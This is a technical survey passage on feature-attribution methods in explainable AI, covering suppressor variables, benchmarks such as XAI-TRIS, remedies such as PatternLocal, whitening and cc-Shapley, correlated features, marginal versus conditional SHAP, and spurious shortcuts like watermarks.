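A second feature rarely contains exactly the same noise as the first. Haufe and several co-authors introduced a more general example in 2014, and Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) analyse it in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*. The class z is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the features are

x₁ = z + η₁

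x₂ = η₂

The noise terms η₁ and η₂ are normally distributed with variances σ₁² and σ₂² and correlation c. Both are independent of the class, so x₂ alone cannot predict the class better than chance.

The best classifier follows from comparing the probability of the features under each class. If both classes have normal distributions with the same covariance matrix Σ, the quadratic terms cancel and the log-odds are a weighted sum of the features. The weights are

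w = Σ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋)

where μ₊ = (1, 0) and μ₋ = (−1, 0) are the class means. Their difference is (2, 0), so w is twice the first column of Σ⁻¹. That column is proportional to (σ₂², −cσ₁σ₂), and therefore

w₂ / w₁ = −cσ₁/σ₂

Multiplying both weights by the same positive number doesn't change the decision, so we can scale them to make w₁² + w₂² = 1:

w₁ = 1 / √(1 + (cσ₁/σ₂)²)

w₂ = −(cσ₁/σ₂) · w₁

With variances of 0.8 and 0.5 and a correlation of 0.8, cσ₁/σ₂ is 1.012. The weights are 0.70 and −0.71, so the feature unrelated to the class gets the slightly larger weight in absolute value.

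The ratio cσ₁/σ₂ is also the slope of the line that best predicts η₁ from η₂. The classifier therefore uses x₂ to predict the noise in x₁ and subtracts the prediction. This reduces the variance of the noise from 0.8 to 0.288 and raises the accuracy from about 87% with x₁ alone to 97%.

Looking only at the highest-scoring features doesn't rule out suppressors. If the noise terms of the informative feature and the suppressor have variances of 1 and 0.15 and a correlation of −0.8, the informative feature gets a weight of 0.44 and the suppressor gets 0.90, about twice as much. The suppressor's weight is positive because the noise terms tend to move in opposite directions.

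### The statistical association property

Haufe and colleagues use this example to test whether attribution methods have what they call the statistical association property. A method has this property if a non-zero score always implies that the feature and the target are statistically dependent:

φⱼ ≠ 0 ⇒ xⱼ and y are not independent

For scores estimated from data, "non-zero" means significantly different from zero. The property requires every feature with a non-zero score to be associated with the target, but an associated feature may still get zero. Even a useless method that gave every feature zero would have the property, so Haufe and colleagues treat it as necessary but not sufficient for a good explanation.

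In their theoretical paper, Wilming and colleagues derived formulas for the scores that common methods give in the Gaussian example. The table shows some results for variances of 0.8 and 0.5 and a correlation of 0.8.

| Method | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.70 | −0.71 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline of zero | 0.70 · x₁ | −0.71 · x₂ |
| Rise in squared error when the feature's weight is set to zero | 1.02 | 0.25 |
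| Rise in squared error when the feature's values are shuffled | 1.91 | 0.51 |
| Covariance of the feature with the output | 0.91 | 0 |

SHAP also violates the property, whether or not it accounts for correlations between features. LIME fits a linear model to the network's outputs near the input, and it violates the property because it recovers the same weights here. Layer-wise relevance propagation violates it too. Counterfactual explanations, which look for the nearest input with a different prediction, change x₂ by about as much as x₁.

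The covariance in the last row is zero for x₂ because the model has removed the noise that x₂ measures. M-plots and FIRM give zero for the same reason. An M-plot shows the model's average output at each value of a feature, and FIRM measures how much that average varies. For x₂, the average is zero at every value.

One version of the Shapley value divides up R², the share of the target's variation that a model explains. It also gives x₂ a score of zero when it uses a single model, but the original procedure, which trains a separate model for each set of features, gives x₂ a non-zero score.

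### Benchmarks with known answers

In their benchmark, Wilming and colleagues tested whether the problem also occurs with more features and trained models. They generated 100 data sets for each of five signal strengths, and each data set had 1,000 images of 8 × 8 pixels. The signal appeared in the upper left and lower left corners, and a pattern of noise appeared in the upper left and upper right. The upper right therefore contained no information about the class, but a model could use it to remove noise from the upper left. All pixels also had correlated noise.

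The researchers trained linear classifiers and checked whether each method ranked pixels with a signal above pixels without one. They measured this by AUROC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. At the highest signal strength, the classifiers were almost perfectly accurate, but the explanations varied:

- LIME and two methods that shuffle feature values levelled off at about 0.6.
- SHAP and layer-wise relevance propagation did moderately well.
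- FIRM, activation patterns, PatternNet and PatternAttribution came close to 1. The last three are remedies for suppressors.

The shuffling methods and layer-wise relevance propagation gave more importance to the noise in the upper right than to the signal in the lower left.

This ranking favours activation patterns by design, because the correct answer is the set of pixels associated with the class, and activation patterns estimate that association. The benchmark also uses absolute values, so it doesn't test the signs. But the high scores in the upper right are clear evidence that many methods highlight suppressors in trained models.

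A later benchmark, XAI-TRIS, extends the test to nonlinear tasks. Clark, Karastoyanov and colleagues (2026) describe it in *The effect of whitening on explanation performance*. The images contain T-shaped and L-shaped figures made of four blocks, on a noisy background. There are four tasks:

- **Linear.** Each image contains a T in one fixed position or an L in another, and the model has to tell which.
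- **Multiplicative.** The task is the same, but the figure multiplies the background instead of being added to it.
- **Rigid.** The figure can appear anywhere, rotated by a multiple of 90 degrees.
- **XOR.** Both figures appear, each either added to the background or subtracted from it. The class depends on whether the two have the same sign.

Each task has a version with independent noise in every pixel and a version with smoothed noise. Smoothing makes neighbouring pixels similar, so a pixel beside a figure reveals some of the noise underneath the figure. The model can use that pixel to remove the noise, which makes the pixel a suppressor.

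The original 2024 XAI-TRIS study found that attribution methods did not highlight the figures consistently. Simple edge detectors, which don't use the model, sometimes did better. In the whitening study, Clark and colleagues found that explanations tended to be less precise with smoothed noise than with independent noise, and they attributed the difference to suppressors.

### Should the score describe the model or the target?

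Haufe and colleagues argue that people who use attributions usually want to learn something about the target. A doctor who sees a highlighted brain region is likely to assume that the region is related to the disease. On this view, a large score for a suppressor is a false positive.

The opposing view is that the model does use the suppressor, so a faithful explanation must include it. Sundararajan and colleagues made this view an axiom in their paper on integrated gradients: if an input and a baseline differ in only one feature and produce different outputs, that feature must get a non-zero score. For example, a baseline of (6, 0) and an input of (6, 5) differ only in x₂, and the output falls from 6 to 1. The axiom requires a non-zero score for x₂, but the association property requires zero, so no method can satisfy both.

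In 2020, Dominik Janzing and two co-authors also attributed the model's output rather than the target, and argued for replacing absent features without regard to their correlation with the others. Even some critics of suppressor scores accept part of this view. Gjølbye and colleagues base their own remedy on the model's output because using the true labels "would explain the task, not the model".

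The right choice depends on what the user wants to know. Effects on the model matter for deciding which inputs a system needs, or for predicting what happens if one fails. If the sensor for x₂ breaks and reads 0, the prediction in the smallest case rises from 1 to 6. A user who saw a score of zero for x₂ could miss that risk. Effects on the model also show how an applicant could change an automated decision.

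Association with the target matters more for scientific discovery, or for checking a model against expert knowledge. It is also necessary when looking for a treatment, but not sufficient. A symptom is associated with a disease, but treating the symptom may not cure the disease.

Haufe and colleagues discuss a hiring model that gives weight to a protected attribute such as sex. The weight alone doesn't show whether the model uses sex to predict performance at work or to remove an irrelevant effect of sex from another feature. In the second case, deleting the attribute would put the irrelevant effect back into the predictions.

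The phrase "uses the feature" is ambiguous. In the smallest example, changing x₂ alone changes the output, but changing the noise d changes both features equally and leaves the output unchanged. Across the data, the output is statistically independent of x₂.

Tests can't settle whether suppressors should receive high scores, because each test assumes an answer. High scores for suppressors do well on ablation tests, since removing a suppressor makes the predictions worse. The same scores count as errors on benchmarks such as XAI-TRIS, which define the correct pixels by their relation to the class. The practical solution is to report a feature's effect on the model and its association with the target as separate numbers.

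### Features that matter only together

The association property also has a weakness. Suppose two independent features are each equally likely to be yes or no, and the target is 1 when exactly one of them is yes. Together the features determine the target, but each alone is independent of it, so the property, taken literally, requires a score of zero for both.

Martin and Haufe (2026) therefore argue in *cc-Shapley* that testing one feature at a time is not enough. Their example is a target that is the product of two features. It works if the features are −1 or 1, but not if they are 0 or 1, because each feature is then associated with the product.

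The XOR task in XAI-TRIS has the same structure. No pixel of the figures is associated with the class by itself, but the benchmark still counts these pixels as correct. Its standard is therefore broader than the association property, because it includes any feature that helps carry the signal.

The four-run test can help distinguish the two situations. In the smallest case, x₁ and x₂ don't interact, and x₁ is associated with the target by itself. In the yes-or-no example, the interaction is large, and neither feature is associated with the target by itself. The test is not conclusive, because a nonlinear model can combine both situations.

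### Activation patterns and PatternAttribution

The oldest of the remedies, from the 2014 paper, replaces a linear model's weights with an activation pattern:

aⱼ = Cov(xⱼ, f(x)) / Var(f(x))

A weight describes how much the output changes when one feature changes and the others stay fixed. The pattern describes how much a feature tends to change in the data when the output rises by one. In the smallest case the output is s, so

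a₁ = Cov(s + d, s) / Var(s) = 1

a₂ = Cov(d, s) / Var(s) = 0

The suppressor has zero covariance with the model's output because the output no longer contains the noise. Computing each feature's covariance with the output requires a representative set of inputs but no labels. The result is a single pattern for the whole model, not an explanation of one prediction.

The method works less well if the model removes only part of the noise. Gjølbye and colleagues note that the suppressor disappears completely in linear discriminant analysis without regularisation. Regularisation can change this because it shrinks the weights. Suppose it gives the model f = x₁ − 0.8x₂, which equals s + 0.2d, and that s and d have variances of 1 and 25. The covariance with the output is then 6 for x₁ and 5 for x₂. The pattern correctly shows that the output rises with x₂, even though x₂ is unrelated to the target.

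Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues extended the idea to neural networks in 2018. Their PatternNet sends activation patterns backwards through the network in place of weights. PatternAttribution multiplies each weight by the corresponding pattern. For a linear model, this gives

φⱼ = wⱼ · aⱼ · f(x)

This is equivalent to using the noise in each feature as the baseline. The method estimates the part of each feature that varies with the output, aⱼf(x), and treats the rest as noise. With s = 1 and d = 5, the baseline is (5, 5). The scores are 1 · (6 − 5) = 1 for x₁ and −1 · (5 − 5) = 0 for x₂. The net is still 1, but the gross falls from 11 to 1.

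In a deep network, PatternAttribution estimates a pattern for every neuron, so it needs the network's internal activations on the training data. It was among the best methods in the linear benchmark of Wilming and colleagues. But its heatmaps for individual images closely matched its average heatmap and barely resembled the images themselves, so the method seemed to reflect the training data more than the individual image.

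The results were also weaker on nonlinear problems. Gjølbye and colleagues report that PatternNet and PatternAttribution had difficulties on XAI-TRIS. PatternAttribution is a deep Taylor decomposition method, and earlier work that Wilming and colleagues cite found that these methods can produce almost any explanation, depending on the baseline.

### PatternLocal

PatternLocal, which Gjølbye and colleagues introduced, computes an activation pattern separately for each prediction. It has three steps:

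1. Fit a linear model w · x to the network's behaviour near the input, for example with LIME.
2. Give each training example a weight that is higher the closer the example is to the input.
3. Using these weighted examples, compute the pattern of the linear model:

aⱼ = Cov(xⱼ, w · x) / (Var(w · x) + λ)

The constant λ keeps the result stable when there are few examples nearby.

Gjølbye and colleagues illustrate the method with three features,

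x₁ = s₁ + d, x₂ = s₂ − d, x₃ = d

and a target that depends on whether s₁ and s₂ have the same sign. The function (x₁ − x₃)(x₂ + x₃) equals s₁s₂, so it solves the task perfectly. Its gradient is (s₂, s₁, s₁ − s₂). If s₁ = 2 and s₂ = −1, the gradient is (−1, 2, 3), and the suppressor x₃ gets the largest value.

The third step removes it. The noise d enters the three features with signs of +, − and +, so the covariance of x₃ with the linear model is

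Var(d) · (w₁ − w₂ + w₃) = Var(d) · (−1 − 2 + 3) = 0

When s₁ and s₂ each have variance 1, the pattern is proportional to (−1, 2, 0). The informative features keep their relative scores, and the suppressor gets zero.

However, this calculation uses covariances from the whole data set, so it is exact only if the neighbourhood is wide enough to include nearly all the data. In a very narrow neighbourhood, the weighting makes the features almost uncorrelated, with equal variances. The pattern is then proportional to the original weights, so the suppressor receives an attribution again. A wide neighbourhood removes suppressors better but describes the individual prediction less well.

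The method also requires enough training examples near each input. Each feature must mean the same thing in every example, which can be true of medical scans taken from a standard angle but often isn't true of ordinary photographs.

On XAI-TRIS images of 64 × 64 pixels, PatternLocal clearly did better than the other methods on the rigid task with independent noise and on the XOR task. On the rigid task with smoothed noise, it beat the other attribution methods, but the edge detectors did about as well or better. In another experiment on the XOR task, Gjølbye and colleagues gradually replaced independent noise with smoothed noise. All the other methods got worse, while PatternLocal stayed stable.

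These comparisons used the correct answers to tune the methods' settings on a separate set of images. PatternLocal had four settings to tune, and several competitors had none. Someone explaining a real model has no correct answers to tune with, so the results may be worse in practice.

The second test used brain scans with artificial lesions, which the network had to classify as compact or irregular. PatternLocal and LIME scored patches of similar pixels instead of single pixels. The table shows the distance the attribution would have to move to match the lesions and the share of the attribution that falls outside them. Lower values are better for both.

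| Method | Distance, all scores | Outside lesions, all scores | Distance, top scores | Outside lesions, top scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatternLocal | 0.166 | 97% | 0.102 | 83% |
| LIME | 0.171 | 97% | 0.196 | 98% |
| Integrated gradients | 0.101 | 89% | 0.166 | 54% |
| Laplace edge detector | 0.131 | 96% | 0.185 | 100% |

When all scores were counted, PatternLocal did worse than integrated gradients and the edge detector on both measures. Gjølbye and colleagues argue that counting only scores above 0.9 is more realistic, because users look mainly at the strongest areas. With that threshold, PatternLocal had the lowest distance. Integrated gradients still placed less of its attribution outside the lesions on average, though its results varied widely between images. The scan results therefore do not support the paper's conclusion that PatternLocal consistently outperforms existing methods.

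### Whitening

Suppressors depend on correlations between features, so another possible remedy is to remove those correlations before training. Whitening replaces the original features with linear combinations that are uncorrelated and have equal variances. It requires only the training inputs, but the user must then train a new model on the transformed features, so whitening can't explain an existing model.

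Clark and colleagues tested four whitening methods and a related technique, partial regression. They first analysed the two-feature Gaussian example. Their approach gives the following results for variances of 0.8 and 0.5 and a correlation of 0.8.

| Transformation | Weight of the new x₂ divided by weight of the new x₁ |
|---|---|
| None | −1.01 |
| Cholesky whitening | −0.63 |
| Sphering | −0.39 |
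| Optimal signal preserving whitening | −0.29 |
| Partial regression | 0 |

Only partial regression gives the second feature a weight of zero. It replaces each feature with the part that the other features cannot predict linearly. The new first feature is x₁ − 1.01x₂, the same subtraction that the best classifier made before, so it still includes the suppressor x₂.

Partial regression also changes the meaning of x₂. In the smallest case, if the variances of s and d are 1 and 25, the new x₂ is approximately −0.96s + 0.04d, which is almost entirely signal with the sign reversed, even though the original x₂ contained no signal. Displaying the new feature's score at the old one's position can therefore be misleading.

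Clark and colleagues also tested the transformations on the smoothed XAI-TRIS images, using sixteen attribution methods and three types of model. On average, sphering, optimal signal preserving whitening and a similar method called symmetric orthogonalisation made explanations almost as good as with independent noise. But the improvement varied between attribution methods and models. Partial regression and Cholesky whitening helped least.

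Partial regression did best in theory but poorly on images. With many pixels, each new feature depends on all the others, and the subtraction no longer isolates the noise. Cholesky whitening depends on the order of the pixels, and the study tested only one order. All five techniques remove only linear relationships. If there are more independent sources of signal and noise than features, whitening has to mix signal and noise in the new features, which can make explanations worse.

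### cc-Shapley

Martin and Haufe use knowledge of causes instead of correlations. Their example is a patient who eats breakfast before a blood test for diabetes. The glucose level is

G = 85 + 0.4C + 40Y + U

where C is the amount of carbohydrate in the breakfast, Y is 1 if the patient has diabetes and 0 otherwise, and U is noise. In this example, 15% of patients have diabetes, and breakfast has no effect on whether they do.

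Suppose a patient has a glucose level of 140 after eating 100 grams of carbohydrate. The probability that the patient has diabetes depends on what the doctor knows.

| Known | Probability of diabetes |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 15% |
| Carbohydrate only | 15% |
| Glucose only | 61% |
| Both | 2% |

The large breakfast explains the high glucose level, so diabetes becomes unlikely. Glucose is a collider here, meaning a variable with two separate causes. Once a doctor knows the value of a collider, learning about one cause gives information about the other, even if the causes are independent.

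The ordinary Shapley value of carbohydrate averages its effect when glucose is unknown (0 points) and its effect when glucose is known (−59 points). The result is about −30 points, as if eating carbohydrate protected against diabetes.

The cc-Shapley value ("causal context Shapley") changes how the other features enter the calculation. Instead of observing their values, it treats them as if someone had set them by intervention. The effect of feature Xⱼ in the context of a set S of other features becomes

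E[Y | Xⱼ, do(S)] − E[Y | do(S)]

where do(S) means setting the features in S from outside. The method then averages these effects with the usual Shapley weights.

Setting glucose to 140 from outside breaks its connection with breakfast and diabetes. The glucose level then gives no information about either, and carbohydrate has an effect of zero. Setting carbohydrate from outside breaks no connections, because no other variable in the example causes it, so glucose keeps its ordinary Shapley value.

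| | Carbohydrate | Glucose | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | −30 | +17 | −13 |
| cc-Shapley value | 0 | +17 | +17 |

Martin and Haufe prove that cc-Shapley gives a feature a score of zero if the causal graph contains no open path between it and the target. Intervening on the other features removes the arrows that lead into them, so it cannot create a connection through a collider. The method therefore has the statistical association property whenever the graph is faithful, i.e. whenever every open path produces a statistical association. The graph in the yes-or-no example above is unfaithful, and cc-Shapley can still give both features the non-zero scores they should have.

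However, cc-Shapley values do not satisfy completeness. In the diabetes example, the two features together lower the probability by 13 points, but their cc-Shapley values add up to +17, so they cannot serve as a breakdown of this prediction. The values also describe the relation between the features and the target, not the behaviour of a particular trained model.

Martin and Haufe tested the idea on 3,000 random linear systems with eight features each. They compared a feature's coefficient with and without a second feature as context. If the second feature was mainly a collider, observing it usually changed the coefficient, while setting it by intervention did not. They used an algorithm to infer the causal graphs from the data, which was possible because the relationships were linear and the noise was not Gaussian.

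In a second simulated diabetes example, ordinary Shapley values for a high body mass index were negative, although the simulation made it a risk factor. The cc-Shapley values were positive. Martin and Haufe also applied the method to measurements of eight proteins, using seven to predict the eighth. For one of the seven, PKC, the ordinary values were mixed or negative, while the cc-Shapley values were slightly positive, as was PKC's effect when studied alone. This agreement is only weak evidence for the method, because the correct scores are unknown and Martin and Haufe themselves argue that studying features one at a time is insufficient.

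The main obstacle to using cc-Shapley is that it needs a causal graph, which in most applications requires expert knowledge. The method also assumes that there are no hidden common causes. It trains two models for every combination of a feature and a context, which becomes impractical as the number of features grows. Each variable must also have a fixed meaning, so cc-Shapley cannot be applied directly to images, where a pixel can show an animal in one photograph and the background in the next.

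## Correlated and spurious features

Suppose two sensors measure the same temperature, so their readings x₁ and x₂ are almost identical. A model trained on both could learn

f = 101x₁ − 100x₂

When both readings are 1, the output is 1. Gradient × input, integrated gradients, the Shapley value and ablation all give x₁ a score of +101 and x₂ a score of −100 when the baseline is zero. The net is 1 and the gross is 201.

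These scores describe the model correctly. If the second sensor fails and reads 0, the output jumps to 101. But they are a poor guide to ordinary predictions, as we can see by rewriting the model:

f = (x₁ + x₂)/2 + 100.5(x₁ − x₂)

If the readings never differ by more than 0.001, the second term never exceeds about 0.1, and the output is close to the average reading. The training data therefore fix the sum of the weights at about 1 but barely constrain their difference. A model with both signs reversed, with weights of −50 and +51, would make almost the same predictions.

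### Near-duplicates and suppressors

Two strongly correlated features with large opposite scores may be near-duplicates, or one may be a suppressor, which can also correlate strongly with the feature it corrects. In the earlier example, x₁ = s + d, x₂ = d and f = x₁ − x₂. If the noise d has 25 times the variance of the signal s, the correlation between x₁ and x₂ is 0.98. Subtracting x₂ from x₁ recovers the signal here, whereas the signal in near-duplicates is in what they share.

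| Check | Near-duplicates, f = 101x₁ − 100x₂ | Suppressor, f = x₁ − x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Raise both inputs by 1 | Output rises by 1 | Output stays the same |
| Replace both inputs with their average | Output hardly changes | Output becomes 0 and the signal is lost |
| Refit with a small penalty on large weights | Weights move to about 0.5 and 0.5 | Weights keep opposite signs |
| Refit without x₂ | Accuracy hardly changes | Accuracy falls |
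| Add up the two scores | +1 | +1 |

Grouping the features, as in the last row, gives a sensible total in both cases but can't tell them apart.

Retraining can also change which of two correlated features looks more important. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, surveyed 77 public data sets, ranking features by average absolute score, and found unstable rankings in 68% of them. In their simplified account of gradient boosting, which trains decision trees one after another, the feature that the first tree picks gets 1/(1 − ρ²) times the importance of the other, where ρ is their correlation. At ρ = 0.9, the ratio is about five.

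Caraker and colleagues prove that no ranking of features can match every model, stay the same after retraining and put every pair in order. If two equally good models rank a pair in opposite orders, a ranking that matches both has to change between them, so it isn't stable. The only way to avoid this is to call the pair a tie. Caraker and colleagues do this by averaging the importance scores of at least 25 retrained models, which reduced reversals to below 1%.

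Averaging signed scores over many refitted models could also bring +101 and −100 closer to +0.5 and +0.5. The averages would describe what the data support, but not the model in use, which would still output 101 if the second sensor failed.

### Two ways to leave out a feature

To compute a Shapley value, the user needs the model's output when some features are missing. Instead of setting them to a fixed baseline, SHAP averages the output over values that they could have had. There are two ways to choose those values:

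marginal: v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest)]

conditional: v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest) | X_S = x_S]

Here x_S stands for the known features and X_rest for the missing ones. The marginal version, also called interventional, draws the missing features from the data regardless of the known ones. The conditional version, also called observational, draws them from cases that match the known ones. The two versions give the same scores when the features are independent.

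The table shows both applied to the examples above. The near-duplicates are exact copies with a mean of zero and a value of 1. In the suppressor example, s and d are independent standard normal variables, with x₁ = 6 and x₂ = 5.

| | Duplicates, marginal | Duplicates, conditional | Suppressor, marginal | Suppressor, conditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output, neither known | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Output, only x₁ known | 101 | 1 | 6 | 3 |
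| Output, only x₂ known | −100 | 1 | −5 | 0 |
| Output, both known | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Score of x₁ | +101 | +0.5 | +6 | +2 |
| Score of x₂ | −100 | +0.5 | −5 | −1 |

For the duplicates, knowing one reading determines the other, so the expected output is already 1 once either is known. The two features share the credit equally.

For the suppressor, knowing that x₁ = 6 suggests that s and d are each about 3, since they have the same variance. The expected output is therefore 6 − 3 = 3. Knowing only that x₂ = 5 says nothing about s, so the expected output stays at 0. Averaging over the two orders gives

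φ₁ = ½(3 − 0) + ½(1 − 0) = 2

φ₂ = ½(0 − 0) + ½(1 − 3) = −1

The conditional version reduces the gross from 11 to 3 but still gives the suppressor a non-zero score, so it doesn't solve the suppressor problem. It also produced the misleading negative score for carbohydrate in Martin and Haufe's diabetes example.

### The case for the marginal version

In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) argue for the marginal version by distinguishing a feature in the world from the number a user enters into the model. Two features may share a cause in the world, but the model's output is caused only by its inputs, and a user can change one input without changing the others. To find an input's effect, they say, we should therefore set that input and leave the distribution of the others unchanged, as the marginal version does. This argument doesn't require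 knowing how the features affect each other in the world.

One example is the model f = x₁ with a second feature x₂ that always equals x₁. Both features are 0 or 1 with equal probability, so when both are 1, the output is 0.5 above its average. Marginal Shapley values assign all 0.5 to x₁, while conditional Shapley values assign 0.25 to each feature, even though the model never uses x₂.

Janzing and colleagues also tested both versions on linear models, including some trained on smartphone sensor data. They defined the correct score as the weight times the feature's distance from its mean, and the marginal scores came closer to it. But that definition is the marginal Shapley value of a linear model, so the experiment shows how accurately the software computes that value without showing that it is the right one to compute.

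The main objection to the marginal version is that it runs the model on impossible inputs. The score of +101 comes from cases where one sensor reads 1 and the other reads something unrelated. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) warns that such inputs can make scores misleading when features are strongly correlated. A variant that draws each missing feature separately worsens the problem because it also breaks the correlations among the missing features. The analysts in that study nevertheless rated this variant the clearest.

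Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional version but approximated it with the marginal one, because conditional expectations are hard to compute. Janzing and colleagues think the marginal version is the better definition. According to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026), recent releases of TreeSHAP, a widely used implementation for decision trees, use the marginal version by default.

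### The case for choosing by purpose

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) argues that neither version is better in general. It recommends the marginal version for explaining a particular model and the conditional version for learning about the world.

Their example of the first purpose is an applicant who wants to know why a bank's model refused a loan. They trained a logistic regression to predict default on loans from LendingClub, a lending platform. For each applicant, they ranked the features by Shapley value and replaced as many as ten of them with their averages, one at a time. The predicted log-odds of default fell much further with the marginal ranking. This has to happen for a linear model, because a feature's marginal score equals the amount the log-odds fall when the feature is set to its average. The result concerns only the predicted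 risk, and changing the feature may not make the applicant more likely to repay.

For the second purpose, they used the activity of 1,000 genes in patients with leukaemia. They chose 40 at random and simulated a drug response by summing their activity and adding noise. They then trained a Lasso, a linear model that tends to keep one feature from a correlated group and drop the rest. Ranking genes by conditional scores recovered more of the 40 than ranking them by marginal scores, because conditional scores also give credit to genes that the Lasso left out.

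Marginal scores did about as well as conditional scores when Chen and colleagues replaced the Lasso with an elastic net, which spreads weight across correlated features. Training the elastic net took seconds, while part of the conditional calculation took six hours. When the aim is to learn about the world, changing the model may therefore be easier than changing the attribution method.

Chen and colleagues used data on 25,535 people to predict deaths within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist measurement. Body mass index was not an input, but when they added it to the list of features to explain, it got non-zero conditional scores and the scores of the other features shrank. Conditional scores could therefore help an auditor find out whether a model indirectly depends on a protected attribute that its developers left out. The danger is that the scores also depend on which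 unused features are on the list.

The conditional version can also give the wrong sign for the effect of changing an input. In the sensor example, it gives x₂ a score of +0.5, although raising x₂ alone by 0.01 lowers the output by 1. The marginal version gives the correct sign, but its score of −100 is almost irrelevant to predictions from working sensors.

*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) proposes a third version, which also counts a feature's effect on the output through the other features it influences. If x₁ causes x₂ in the sensor example, setting x₁ to 1 also sets x₂ to 1, but setting x₂ does not change x₁. The scores are then +51 and −50. If the temperature causes both readings, setting one does not change the other, and the scores are the same as the marginal scores. The user therefore needs to know why the features are correlated.

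Chen and colleagues suggest avoiding the choice by describing the input with independent factors. In the suppressor example, these are s and d, and the model is f = s. Both versions then give s a score of 1 and d a score of 0. Such factors are difficult to find in real data.

### Watermarks and visual salience

Unlike a suppressor, a spurious feature (or shortcut) is associated with the target in the training data, but that association doesn't hold where the model is used.

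The watermark experiment by Clark and colleagues, introduced in the first section, compared these two cases using 9,600 photographs of cats and dogs. They explained each trained network's outputs on the same test images, with and without the watermark. They then divided the average absolute score in the watermarked area by the average over the whole image, so a value of 1 means the area got no special emphasis. The table shows the results for photographs of dogs.

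| Watermark in training | Integrated gradients, with watermark | Integrated gradients, without | LRP-αβ, with watermark | LRP-αβ, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On 80% of dogs, 20% of cats | 1.80 | 1.11 | 1.94 | 1.00 |
| On half of each | 1.64 | 1.04 | 1.62 | 0.97 |
| None | 2.31 | 1.20 | 2.87 | 1.15 |

The ratio rose whenever the watermark was visible, whether or not the network had learned to use it. This is why the presence of the watermark explained much more of the variation than its relation to the class did. An edge detector, which doesn't use the network, gave a ratio of 1.58 on the watermarked dogs.

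Clark and colleagues conclude that the scores mainly reflect salience, or how much a structure stands out in the image, and are largely independent of the model. The claim of independence is too strong. Across all three training sets, the choice of training set explained 8% to 31% of the variation, mostly because networks that had never seen a watermark gave it the highest scores. Those networks may have been sensitive to the watermark, since their AUROC fell from 0.90 on clean images to 0.87 when half of each class had it. The scores may therefore reflect a real effect on the output, but not a shortcut that the network learned.

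Part of the salience effect also comes from the baseline. In a second run, Clark and colleagues reversed the colour encoding so that 0 meant white and 1 meant black. The networks performed equally well, but LRP-ε and a gradient-based version of SHAP now gave the watermarked area lower scores when the light watermark was present. Integrated gradients did the same for the networks trained with watermarks. We would expect this from methods that compare with zero, since light pixels were now close to the baseline.

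A better baseline for this question is the same photograph without the watermark. If the method is complete and gives unchanged pixels a score of zero, as integrated gradients does, the scores on the changed pixels add up to the watermark's effect on the output.

The researchers found a similar pattern with brightness. They trained networks to tell animals from vehicles after darkening half of the animal images and brightening half of the vehicle images. The networks' AUROC fell from 0.97 to 0.64 when brightness no longer depended on the class, so they had relied heavily on brightness. But for four of the five methods, the share of the attribution on the lightness channel depended mainly on how bright the test image was. The fifth, deconvolution, gave lightness more weight in darkened and brightened images only when the network had learned the shortcut.

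All of these tests used absolute values, default settings and similar convolutional networks, so they don't show whether the signs would have separated the cases better.

*Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) reports a more encouraging result with a different method, on small photographs of dogs, ships and cars. The more often a patch appeared in training, the more of the highest-scoring pixels fell on it. This may reflect how common the patch was rather than its correlation with the class, because the paper reports no results for a patch that was common but unrelated to the class.

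### Horses, boats and aeroplanes

The best-known success of attribution in this area also involves a watermark. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, compared two image classifiers on the PASCAL VOC photographs. One was a neural network and the other used Fisher vectors, an older technique that summarises small patches of an image. They recognised horses about equally well, with average precision of 81.6% and 80.5%.

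Layer-wise relevance propagation showed that the Fisher vector classifier relied on the lower left corner of the image, where about a fifth of the horse photographs had a source tag. When Lapuschkin and colleagues removed the tag from a horse photograph, the classifier no longer detected a horse. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car, it did. The neural network's prediction and heatmap for the horse photograph hardly changed when they removed the tag.

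Clark and colleagues object that a conspicuous tag might have received a high score even if the classifier hadn't relied on it. The neural network's heatmap is some evidence against this, since it didn't highlight the same tag. But the two classifiers were very different and Lapuschkin and colleagues used different propagation rules for them, so the comparison doesn't isolate what each had learned. The heatmap that did highlight the tag suggested what to cut, but it is the cutting and pasting that settles the matter.

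In the same study, the Fisher vector classifier recognised boats largely by the water around them. In several photographs the water got positive scores, while the boats got negative ones because they hid part of the water. A shipwreck on land produced strong evidence against "boat". Negative scores on the object a model is supposed to recognise can therefore indicate a shortcut elsewhere in the picture.

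Inspecting heatmaps one by one can miss spurious features. Lapuschkin and colleagues had inspected all 20 classes by hand without noticing that the neural network used the padding at the edges of images to recognise aeroplanes. They found this only when they grouped similar heatmaps automatically and saw an unexpected cluster. They then changed the padding, which strongly affected the network's output.

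### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues asked whether attribution helps someone who doesn't know what the shortcut is. They trained models on X-rays of hands and knees and on photographs of dogs, adding a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the images in one class.

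They first checked which models relied on the added signal. They took images that the model had not assigned to the affected class, added the signal and measured the share that the model then assigned to that class. They classed a model as relying on the signal if this share was above 85%, and as normal if it was below 10% for every signal and class.

They then compared each heatmap with an ideal one that highlighted only the signal, using a similarity measure that equals 1 for identical images. The table gives the results for integrated gradients on images with the tag.

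| Data set | Model relies on the tag | Normal model |
|---|---|---|
| Hand X-rays | 0.67 | 0.46 |
| Knee X-rays | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| Dog breeds | 0.79 | 0.77 |

Integrated gradients usually highlighted the tag when the model relied on it, but on the dog photographs they highlighted it almost as much when the model didn't. This agrees with the watermark study. When the shortcut was the blurred background, all the attribution methods revealed it poorly, even though the researchers knew where to look.

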